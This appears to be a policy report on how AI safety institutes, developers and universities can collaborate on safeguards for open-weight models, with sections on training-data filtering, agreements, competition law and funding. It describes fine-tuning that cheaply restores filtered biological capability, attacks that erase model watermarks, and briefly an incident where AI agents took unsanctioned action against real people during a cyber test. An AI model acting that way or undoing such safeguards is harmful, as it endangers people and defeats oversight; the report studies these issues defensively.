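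Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material that a user gives it, for instance through a web search. The team notes that a person who can find such material doesn't need the model to find it, although a beginner might still need help understanding it. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, reduced this problem and worked well alongside filtering. None of the defences, alone or together, held against every combination of attacks.

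Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular facts. Their study tested only biology, but if they are right, filtering may do less about hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

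The team also rewrote the sensitive documents to contain false information and trained models on them, hoping this would make the correct information harder to teach later than if the models had learned nothing about the subject. The false documents gave no clear benefit, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. A company might have kept this result private, and another group might then have spent money repeating the work.

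Anthropic reached a similar conclusion separately. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful skills. Maiwald and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, in which filtering reduced the targeted capabilities more in larger models than in smaller ones. This is encouraging because the most capable open-weight models are much larger than any in these studies.

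### Who supplied what

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, and her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the training and filtering. Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attempts to break the models and the comparison with other defences. Dividing the work this way was sensible because people who build a safeguard usually hope it will hold.

Seven of the ten authors worked for UK AISI and three for EleutherAI. The University of Oxford (2025) presents the research as a joint project of all three organisations, but both Oxford authors, Yarin Gal and Xander Davies, also belonged to UK AISI, so it is hard to tell what the university contributed separately. Collaborations may start faster through people who hold posts at both a university and an institute than through an agreement between the two.

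CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters, and the tests of fine-tuning ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. UK AISI supplied staff and skill in attacking models. A coordinator, named in the paper's acknowledgements, organised the work between the two main partners.

The team released its models and code so that others could study the effect of removing particular data, but did not release its dataset of filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues later published the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

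No developer of a leading open-weight model took part in the joint research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported filtering harmful material from training data, but the UK AI Security Institute noted in August 2025 that the public did not know the details of their methods or how well they worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the research changed what these companies do. An institute could ask each developer the same few questions about what it removed and how it checked the result, and publish the answers.

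### The same method in protein models

On 26 October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough to share and modify easily. They could also help a malicious user design a more dangerous virus.

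Some developers had already adopted filtering. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues wanted to know how well such filtering lasts as a safeguard. Seven of them worked at UK AISI, and their partners came from Oxford, the Broad Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They also used British public computing.

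They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained without certain viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8 per cent of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 per cent.

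One of their tests compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the model ranks the mutations perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model's score rose by only 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, the filtered model gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered one, which shows that the filter's effect was selective.

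The effect was uneven, though. The researchers averaged results from 31 viral experiments, but retroviruses were the only virus family for which they could be confident that the largest model had become worse at predicting mutations. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on how well the model predicted viral sequences.

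Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought nearly all the lost ability back. The most expensive case, for the largest model, took at most 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> a second, and the researchers assumed that it would reach 34 per cent of its top speed:

24 × 10<sup>18</sup> / (0.34 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours

At $4 an hour, that costs just under $80. The cost rose with model size, and the model with 650 million parameters needed at most 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations on the same measure, about a fifth as many. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model with 3 trillion parameters would need about $80,000 of computing. This is a rough guess, because it extends the trend a thousandfold and no protein model is anywhere near that size.

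The protein study is more discouraging than *Deep Ignorance* because most protein sequences are already in public databases, so an attacker can find the missing data without paying experts to assemble it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. One result supports controls on data, because the filtered models did not generalize from the virus families in their training data to the missing ones. Withholding newly collected sequences might therefore keep a capability out of reach for some time.

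Work by others supports similar conclusions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may retain useful signals about viruses even without fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, but not to stop them. It adds that getting around the filter has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write code could reduce both, which would bring the true cost of getting around the filter closer to the price of computing.

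The same agents could weaken controls on access. On the day it reported the protein results, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild a biological AI tool from limited published information. If they can, withholding the original tool gains less time. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could take this work further with help from Google DeepMind. The company plans to work with the lab and offer trusted access to its specialised science models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

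The researchers had the budget for only one training run per model, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. They used one family of models, which is weaker on viruses than several others. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They withheld the weights, the removed data and the fine-tuning code because the main finding could help an attacker, so other groups will find this study harder to check than *Deep Ignorance*. Any joint project on open-weight safeguards has to balance letting others check its work against the risk of helping attackers, and the partners should agree on what they will publish before they know the results.

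### Problems that one group can't solve alone

In 2025, UK AISI staff helped write a research agenda on open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, the agenda finds gaps in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and post-release monitoring, and concludes that researchers have badly neglected safety tools made for open weights. Four problems show why the work needs several parties.

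The UK AI Security Institute lists the link between training data and harmful capabilities as a major open problem. Large developers have the data and the big models but rarely publish the details, while universities can publish everything but can usually afford only small models. Neither may know which facts would most help a weapons programme. An institute could let a developer check its training-data filter against secret material without handing that material over.

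**Training methods that survive tampering.** The UK AI Security Institute says that someone can undo current defences of this kind in minutes with a few dozen examples. The field needs better defences, and it needs people other than their inventors to attack them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies which found that an earlier defence, TAR, struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models worse at unrelated tasks. If an institute tested every proposed defence in the same way, developers would not have to rely on one that only its inventors had tested.

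Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to biological risk. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at the American research organisation RAND, describes a similar difficulty with language models in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and the later steps are very hard to test safely. Laboratory scientists would have to work with people who understand the models and officials who know about real threats.

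**Finding altered copies.** Methods for tracing altered copies of a model already exist, but the UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to build them into their systems. Developers would have to mark their weights, researchers would have to test how easily the marks can be removed, and hosting sites would have to check for them. The marks would be of little use if only one developer and one site adopted them.

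Guerra doubts that developers can ever build fully tamper-resistant safeguards. She wants several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for early signs of misuse. If she is right, a collaboration on open-weight safety shouldn't focus only on the model, and companies that sell DNA may be as useful to include as those that publish weights.

### Shared software

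Shared tools let people work together without meeting. UK AISI published its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024. According to UK AISI, it covers the parts most tests need: writing prompts, letting a model use tools, holding a conversation over several turns, and having another model grade the answers. In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

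Suppose a university group wants to know whether fine-tuning has made a medical model less safe. If it writes its own test, it has to decide how to word each question, how many attempts to allow and how to grade a partial answer. Another group might choose differently and get a different score for the same model. If both use the same published test, they can debate the model's safety instead of the test's design. The university group can also run the test on the model before and after fine-tuning, and the developer can repeat both runs.

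In an open-source project, a contributor usually submits code, a maintainer reads it and asks for changes, and the project adds the code once the maintainer is satisfied. A safety test needs a stricter review than most software. The reviewer should check that the test reproduces any results its inventors have published, that its grading agrees with human judgement, and that its questions don't reveal dangerous information. Someone also has to update the test when models or other software change. Academics get little credit for this maintenance, so it is a good job for an institute with permanent staff.

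An institute can share a test without revealing all its questions by publishing the program and only a few sample questions. Each partner can then run the program on questions of its own.

UK AISI has continued to add tools, including a kit for running agents in isolated computer environments (August 2025), a library for experiments on controlling AI agents (October 2025), and a benchmark of whether agents can break out of isolation (March 2026). It later released optstop, which reduces the computing a test needs by ending it once the result is stable enough. This saving could help university groups most.

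In June 2026 UK AISI released an Engineering Playbook that explains how the pieces fit together. It wrote the playbook both for single researchers running a first evaluation and for organisations that want to build a complete testing platform, which it describes as "building their own AISI". A new institute in a country with few AI engineers could save a lot of time by using the playbook.

There is limited evidence of how widely these tools are used. At least one other large institute, CAISI, builds its tests on Inspect, the free software that UK AISI uses. UK AISI also reports that a community of users has built on and extended the code. But most of what UK AISI has published shows how much it has released, with little indication of how many people use it. Better evidence would be a count of the outside tests it has accepted, or of open-weight developers' safety reports that rely on Inspect.

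Other organisations also make evaluation tools. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran their tests of general ability on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from EleutherAI, although seven of them worked for the institute that makes Inspect. This suggests that an institute adds most where existing tools are weak, such as in tests of agents that need careful isolation.

The advantage of free software over other kinds of collaboration is that developers can use it without signing an agreement, attending a meeting or asking permission. An engineer at Moonshot or Z.ai could run the institute's tests even if relations between their governments ruled out a formal partnership. The institute wouldn't necessarily learn the results, but the developer might find a fault before publishing the weights.

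### Best practice, but for which developers?

On 12 October 2026 UK AISI published a plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It sets out what the institute sees as the new challenges for frontier AI organisations, the technical practices they need most urgently, and how it will develop those practices with industry and others. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models, whether or not their weights are public, so the plan could cover a company such as Moonshot. Whether it does in practice will depend on who helps to write the details.

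UK AISI's partners are mostly companies that sell closed models. It has announced voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It has announced no similar partnership with Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Practices that come mainly from closed-model companies may assume that the developer can watch how people use a model and correct it later.

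Some practices would work for both. A developer that uses its own AI agents to write code faces the same risk of losing control of them whether it plans to sell the model or give it away. Secure testing also matters for both. UK AISI learned its importance when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The institute disclosed the incident and described its security changes on 1 October. Having admitted its own failure, it is in a better position to ask companies to admit theirs.

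Open-weight models need additional practices before release. The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist of questions that a developer could answer to summarise how it managed the risks of an open-weight release. The institute could make this checklist part of the new plan and try it first with OpenAI and Google, which publish some open-weight models and already work with the institute. A version that those companies had used would be easier to offer to other developers.

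A short checklist would have to suit developers with much less money than OpenAI. A young company can answer questions about its training data cheaply, but it may not be able to pay for a worst-case test of the kind OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The institute could run part of that test for the company, or accept a cheaper test and state what that test leaves out. Moonshot and Z.ai have recently launched models some time before releasing the weights, and the checklist would be most useful to them between those two dates.

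## How is such a collaboration set up?

An institute can organise joint work through a consortium with many members, a research contract with a few partners, a memorandum of understanding with a developer, or a separate foundation. The choice affects who may join, what binds the parties, who owns the results and what the parties may publish. In the United States, both consortium members and research partners sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside parties share work and results. A CRADA with a few parties is probably the best choice for research on an open-weight safeguard, because it can protect secrets and settle the publication terms in advance. A memorandum is quicker to agree on but is usually not legally binding.

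### NIST's consortium

NIST began recruiting for its consortium in November 2023, the day after the United States announced its institute. NIST (2023) described the consortium as "a convening space for an informed dialogue" and asked members to contribute expertise, models, data or facilities. According to NIST, more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest, and more than 200 had joined by 8 February 2024. MeriTalk (2026) reports that membership later exceeded 280, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits and local governments.

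On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. Some of the old work continues, but NIST has added innovation and the promotion of American AI systems to its goals.

Any organisation with legal status can apply, including a foreign one, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST screens each applicant and then signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with it. The agreement must name every person who takes part, even informally, and new team members cannot take part until NIST signs an amendment. These rules suit a company with a stable team but are awkward for a university laboratory whose students change often. They also exclude loose groups of volunteers, who do much of the work on open models but may have no legal entity to sign for them.

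The consortium has six task groups, and none of their descriptions mention open-weight models. The last column of the table lists possible contributions from each group to work on these models.

| Task group | Its work | Possible use for open-weight safety |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Drafts | Early drafts of testing standards | Define when a fine-tuned model needs a new test |
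| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Tools for assessing risks and impacts | Record harms from adapted models |
| Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A list of gaps in the science of evaluation | Include safeguards that survive fine-tuning |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations | Work with the intelligence research agency IARPA on errors, leaks and attacks | Test whether hidden instructions can hijack a model |
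| Documentation Cards | Templates for describing data, models and tests | Tell later users what the developer checked |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Exchange of measurement methods | Compare ways to filter training data |

The chemical and biological group is the closest fit, because the best evidence on durable safeguards comes from biology. But getting into such work may be harder than joining the consortium. NIST alone will decide which members may join separate groups on national-security research, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

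Outsiders know very little about what the consortium has done. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. According to its page for applicants, NIST gives the contract template only to qualifying applicants and the complete list of activities only to members. A task group could therefore be working on open-weight models without the public knowing. NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the new groups by their results. However, the consortium had already existed for more than two years by then.

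NIST also controls what members say about the consortium. They may describe their membership only in a fixed statement, which includes a sentence that NIST does not endorse products. Members must also send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. The fixed statement is reasonable because it stops companies from using membership as a safety certificate. Clearance for opinion articles is harder to justify, especially for academics, whose value to the public depends on their freedom to criticise the project. It is unclear from the FAQs whether research papers need clearance too.

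### A research contract with one partner

Under the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory can sign a CRADA with companies, universities, foundations, state governments and other bodies. The laboratory can supply staff, equipment and services but can't give its partners money, although they can pay the laboratory. A small developer that needs a grant to take part will therefore have to get it elsewhere.

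The default rules on ownership were written to help companies bring inventions to market. A partner can keep an invention that only its own employees made, and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. If the laboratory's employees helped make it, the partner can choose an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed beforehand. That would be a poor result for a shared safeguard, because one developer could stop its competitors from using the safeguard.

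The parties can agree to more open terms. For example, one CRADA from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence dedicated all inventions to the public domain and barred the exchange of proprietary information. Similar terms would work for a public benchmark, but not for a test that uses a developer's unreleased weights. A safeguard project may therefore need to put its results in the public domain while strictly protecting what each party brings.

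CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes free software for working with private data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into testing AI systems while keeping the data, model or benchmark confidential. The two organizations will use OpenMined's PySyft software, and CAISI plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't give the terms for ownership or publication.

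With software of this kind, a researcher writes a program and sends it to the organisation that holds the data. The organisation checks the program, runs it on its own machines and releases only the answer. An institute could use this to count the documents about dangerous pathogens that remain in a developer's training data, without taking a copy. If the institute's list of pathogens is secret too, the parties also need something like a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't read.

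Open-weight models need this protection mainly before release, since the institute can run its own copy afterwards. The training data usually stays private even after release, so OpenMined's approach could still help the institute check claims about how it was filtered.

### Memoranda with developers

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. One example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which DSIT, the ministry that contains UK AISI, published in full. It runs for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and creates no financial commitments. Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information about their capabilities. The memorandum doesn't specify how early UK AISI gets access or who owns joint work, and it doesn't mention open-weight models.

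The same memorandum covers Google's possible supply of AI to government departments and schools. It sensibly rules out any advantage for Google in public contracts. Still, a ministry that hopes to use a company's products may find it awkward if its own institute publishes a damaging test of them. A separate agreement for safety work would make the institute look more independent.

Google DeepMind and UK AISI also have a research memorandum, in which the company promises access to its models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The first topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how AI affects people socially and emotionally, and how it may affect the economy. UK AISI's partnership with Microsoft is closer to the needs of open-weight developers. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering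 with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, along with research on how conversational systems treat people in sensitive situations.

The American agreements concentrate more on testing. The first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were also memoranda, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI continued this approach; the White House later had their announcement removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these agreements allow tests in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that CAISI can measure the underlying capability. By May 2026,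 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Microsoft signed with both institutes, and the two programmes differ. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the work with CAISI as developing shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour and misuse. The datasets could help an open-weight developer if the parties publish them. Microsoft promises to share what it learns but doesn't commit to releasing the data.

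Developers can cooperate under these arrangements even though they are not legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and both companies then wrote publicly about the work. But an open-weight developer has less commercial reason to keep an unenforceable promise, especially when testing could delay a release.

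A memorandum for open-weight models would also need to specify how many weeks before publication the institute will receive the weights, whether the institute may fine-tune the model for harmful uses, and who will see the results. Google would be a good company to try this with because it has agreements with both institutes.

### A separate foundation

Singapore chose a more permanent arrangement. In June 2023 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industry, set up the AI Verify Foundation as a non-profit subsidiary. The authority wanted companies and researchers to help improve AI Verify, a set of tools it had developed for testing AI systems. The foundation is separate from Singapore's safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre.

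Organisations can join the foundation without signing a contract for a particular research project. The premier members at launch were the authority, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singapore firm Aicadium. Premier members help set the foundation's direction. More than 60 other organisations joined as general members, which have less influence over its direction. Large companies are therefore likely to have the most say in what the foundation builds.

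The foundation releases its testing code under an open licence, so anyone may use and change it, including developers that never join. Members therefore can't block a competitor from using the code, as they might with an exclusive licence under a CRADA. The original toolkit didn't cover large language models, but in 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a free tool for testing them (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

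A foundation is most useful for tools that need years of maintenance. It can keep the same code and members as projects start and end, and its separate legal identity gives it some independence from ministers. That independence is limited in Singapore, where a government authority owns the foundation. Setting up a new legal body for a one-year experiment would be excessive, but an existing foundation could maintain the results.

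### Confidentiality and public access

An American institute has to protect its partners' secrets while following government transparency laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a company may doubt that an agency will apply the exemption correctly.

A CRADA protects confidential information more strongly. The law forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that a partner supplies. It also lets the laboratory director protect commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years, including from public-records requests. NIST doesn't treat anything in a letter of interest as confidential, so it tells applicants to the consortium to leave proprietary information out.

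The five-year rule protects a company that wants to turn the research into a product. In a safety project, it could also keep an embarrassing result from the public. Using the rule is optional, so the parties can agree in the contract to publish test results by a fixed date and withhold only trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders to get collective advice. Such a committee generally needs a charter, balanced membership, public notice of its meetings and records open to the public. The Act generally doesn't cover people who exchange information, give individual opinions or do joint research. An institute could probably ask partners to test a safeguard without falling under these rules, but if it asked them to agree on whether the government should make the safeguard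 compulsory, it might unintentionally create an advisory committee.

NIST's consortium does research under contracts, which probably keeps it outside the Act. Being outside the Act makes confidential work easier, but it also helps explain why the public sees so little of the consortium's work. An institute can stay outside the Act and still publish its membership, agendas, project goals and a yearly account of results without revealing any company's secrets.

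### When rivals agree on safety

Companies worry about competition law because it bars competitors from cooperating to fix prices, divide customers or limit what they sell. Developers who build a safety test together aren't doing any of these things, but if they agree to delay their models, they might be limiting output. A good safety reason doesn't necessarily protect them, and a government institute's presence doesn't make them immune.

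Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already prevents useful work. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion, but an answer often takes months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous weakness. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

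The article comes from people who helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in describing the problem as severe. Companies have done some joint work without a new law, including the shared risk tests from NVIDIA's alliance. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though Lawfare suggests that they may have kept to released models because they feared scrutiny by regulators. The legal doubt probably matters less for shared tools than for agreements about unreleased models and launch dates.

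The bill is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which a senator and a representative from each party introduced on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to reduce six kinds of risk. These include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also cover agreements to delay a model because of these risks, if the companies told the Department of Justice first.

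A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using what they learned for other purposes. The Department of Justice could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risk worse. A joint filter for dangerous biology could qualify for protection, but an agreement about abusive images probably wouldn't. Small developers would get the same protection as large ones, which matters for open weights because many small developers can't afford a long legal review.

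### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 would give companies a similar exemption in return for regular open-weight releases, each subject to independent evaluation. The Manhattan Institute thinks American releases are too irregular for other businesses to plan around. Regular releases would give those businesses an alternative to Chinese models, and hosting companies would compete to offer the American models cheaply.

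The plan requires models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal their developers' most valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models will meet all three conditions. It points out that openness doesn't make a model weak, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 tests.

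The main objection is that nobody can undo a mistaken release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made this point, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Companies that sell closed models gain from the argument, but it is correct about published weights. A schedule makes the problem worse if a developer could lose its legal protection by missing a date, because the developer and the evaluator would both feel pressure to pass a doubtful model.

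Limiting the duty to older models would answer part of the objection. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, a year-old American model may add little to what attackers can already download. The evaluator would have to check this for each kind of harm, because the gap could be different in biology. The contract should also let a developer keep its protection when it withholds a model that failed the evaluation.

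The trade might also reduce sharing, because a developer that considers open release too risky would have to give up the protection. The public benefits when developers warn one another about a dangerous fault, whether or not they publish any weights. The bill in Congress avoids discouraging such warnings by requiring nothing in return. It seems better to protect narrow safety cooperation on its own and to encourage open releases in some other way, such as Hedlin's proposed payments for models that meet safety criteria.

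### An illustration: one year, five partners

Suppose an American institute wants a reliable way to recognise altered copies of open-weight models. A university would design hidden marks, and two developers would put them in their models' weights. The institute would try to remove the marks, and a site that hosts models would check uploads for them. The project, its partners and all its numbers are invented.

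In the first month, the institute publishes a one-page description of the problem and invites applications. It picks one large developer and one small one so that the result also suits companies without big budgets. It chooses a separate agreement over the NIST consortium because the agreement can give the university clearer rights to publish. If a foreign developer applies, the institute checks whether it can accept the company before anyone shares confidential information.

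**Agreement, months 2 and 3.** All five sign one CRADA. The head of the parent agency may have 30 days by law to reject or change it, so the institute allows time for that. The partners put the marking method in the public domain, while each developer keeps its weights and training data. The university may publish after each partner has had 30 days to remove its own trade secrets. Nobody may remove an unfavourable finding, and the university doesn't need the institute's permission to publish. That last term matters because the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

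The lawyers also let the developers discuss technical results, but not prices, customers or release dates. Each partner will decide for itself whether to use the marks afterwards. If the developers and the host agreed to exclude every model without a mark, they might shut out competitors and break competition law. The institute asks only for research results, so that the group doesn't become an advisory committee.

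In the **design phase (months 4 to 6)**, the university builds the marks and each developer adds them to an unreleased model. The partners agree that the developers will give their weights to the institute and the university, but not to each other. The host supplies other published models so that the team can check whether the detector wrongly flags them as copies.

Before testing begins, the partners agree on the standard a detector must meet. Suppose the host has a million models, of which 2,000 are altered copies of the two marked models. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the copies will catch 1,800. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other models, it will also flag about 1,000 models from innocent uploaders. At 1 in 10,000, the number falls to about 100, which the host's staff can check by hand. The partners therefore require the detector to find 90 per cent of copies after ordinary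 fine-tuning and to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 of the other models.

A small sample can't show that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 1 in 10,000 models. If the detector raises none on *n* unrelated models, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The team therefore needs about 30,000 models without a single false alarm. No university could easily collect and process that many models alone, so the host's contribution is essential.

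In months 7 to 9, the institute tests the detector by fine-tuning, compressing and merging the marked models, and then by trying to erase the marks. The detector passes the false-alarm test and recognises 94 per cent of the copies with ordinary alterations. It recognises only 35 per cent of the copies from which the institute tried to erase the mark, so the partners have to decide whether the overall result is a success.

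The partners decide to continue with a narrower purpose. The marks can help a host warn a clinic that its adapted model came from one with a known fault, because the clinic has no reason to hide the connection. The host can't reliably use the marks to identify a copy that a criminal has altered. The partners agree to state both detection rates whenever they describe the method.

**Trial, month 10.** The host runs the detector on new uploads for four weeks without removing anything. It decides that a match will trigger a private notice to the uploader, with a way to appeal. Each developer decides separately whether to keep the mark in its published version. The small developer keeps it, while the large one waits for the written results before deciding.

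**Publication, months 11 and 12.** The university drafts the paper and the partners begin their 30-day review. The hardest decision is whether to publish the institute's methods for removing marks. Other researchers need them to check the result, but anyone who wanted to hide a copy could use them too. The partners publish the detector, the detection rates and a general description of the attacks, and give the full attack code only to researchers whom the university has vetted. The agreement set out this option in month 3, so no partner can use the risk of misuse as a late excuse to suppress the paper.

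The paper appears at the end of the year. An open-source foundation agrees to maintain the detector, and the university keeps a public list of known ways to defeat it. Before the CRADA ends, the institute decides whether to repeat its attacks the following year, since new fine-tuning methods may remove a mark that survives today's.

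## Who pays, and what does the money buy?

Governments pay most of the institutes' running costs, and companies and charities help fund outside researchers. UK AISI has a planned budget of £60 million for 2026/27, and the American institute has about $15 million for 2026. UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded £27 million, mostly for research on AI systems that might act against their users' wishes. Little of that work deals directly with people who misuse open-weight models. Grants also tend to stop once a tool is finished, but safety tests for open-weight models need upkeep as new models and attacks appear.

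### What the institutes cost

In October 2025 DSIT, then UK AISI's parent ministry, set out £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The ministry meant this money to maintain current operations. The drop to £60 million is a 9 per cent cut before inflation, while the ministry expected its total research budget to grow in real terms.

Two events in 2026 changed this situation. In July a new government under Andy Burnham decided to disband DSIT and create a larger department for business, science and trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change would take 12 months and asked for reassurance about UK AISI. Then the Budget of 28 October gave the institute an extra £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It is unclear how many years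 this money covers. If ministers spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, UK AISI would have £100 million a year.

The American institute has $10 million from Congress for 2026. It also has half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow, while the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

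In July 2026 Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim is about right, although it fits UK AISI's 2025/26 budget better than its current one. At about $1.33 to the pound, the £66 million budget for 2025/26 is worth $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, and the £60 million for 2026/27 is worth $80 million, or 5.3 times. Without the loan, CAISI would have an eighth of UK AISI's current budget.

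The staff claim is harder to check. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. By Transformer's ratio, CAISI would then have about 33 people at most, but there appears to be no official American headcount to compare with this estimate. Current official figures for the Canadian institute's annual budget and staff are not readily available either.

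Salaries probably take up a fairly small part of UK AISI's budget. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, so 100 people at the top rate would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million budget. The rest has to cover pensions and other employment costs, computing, secure facilities and any grants. The ministry's plan doesn't show how much of the £60 million UK AISI passes to others.

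### Two smaller grant schemes

UK AISI has run three main grant schemes. The table gives the size of each and its state when UK AISI last described it.

| Scheme | Opened | Planned total | Size of grant | Awards | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 | Closed to applicants |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | No count found | Unclear |
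| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | Closed to applicants |

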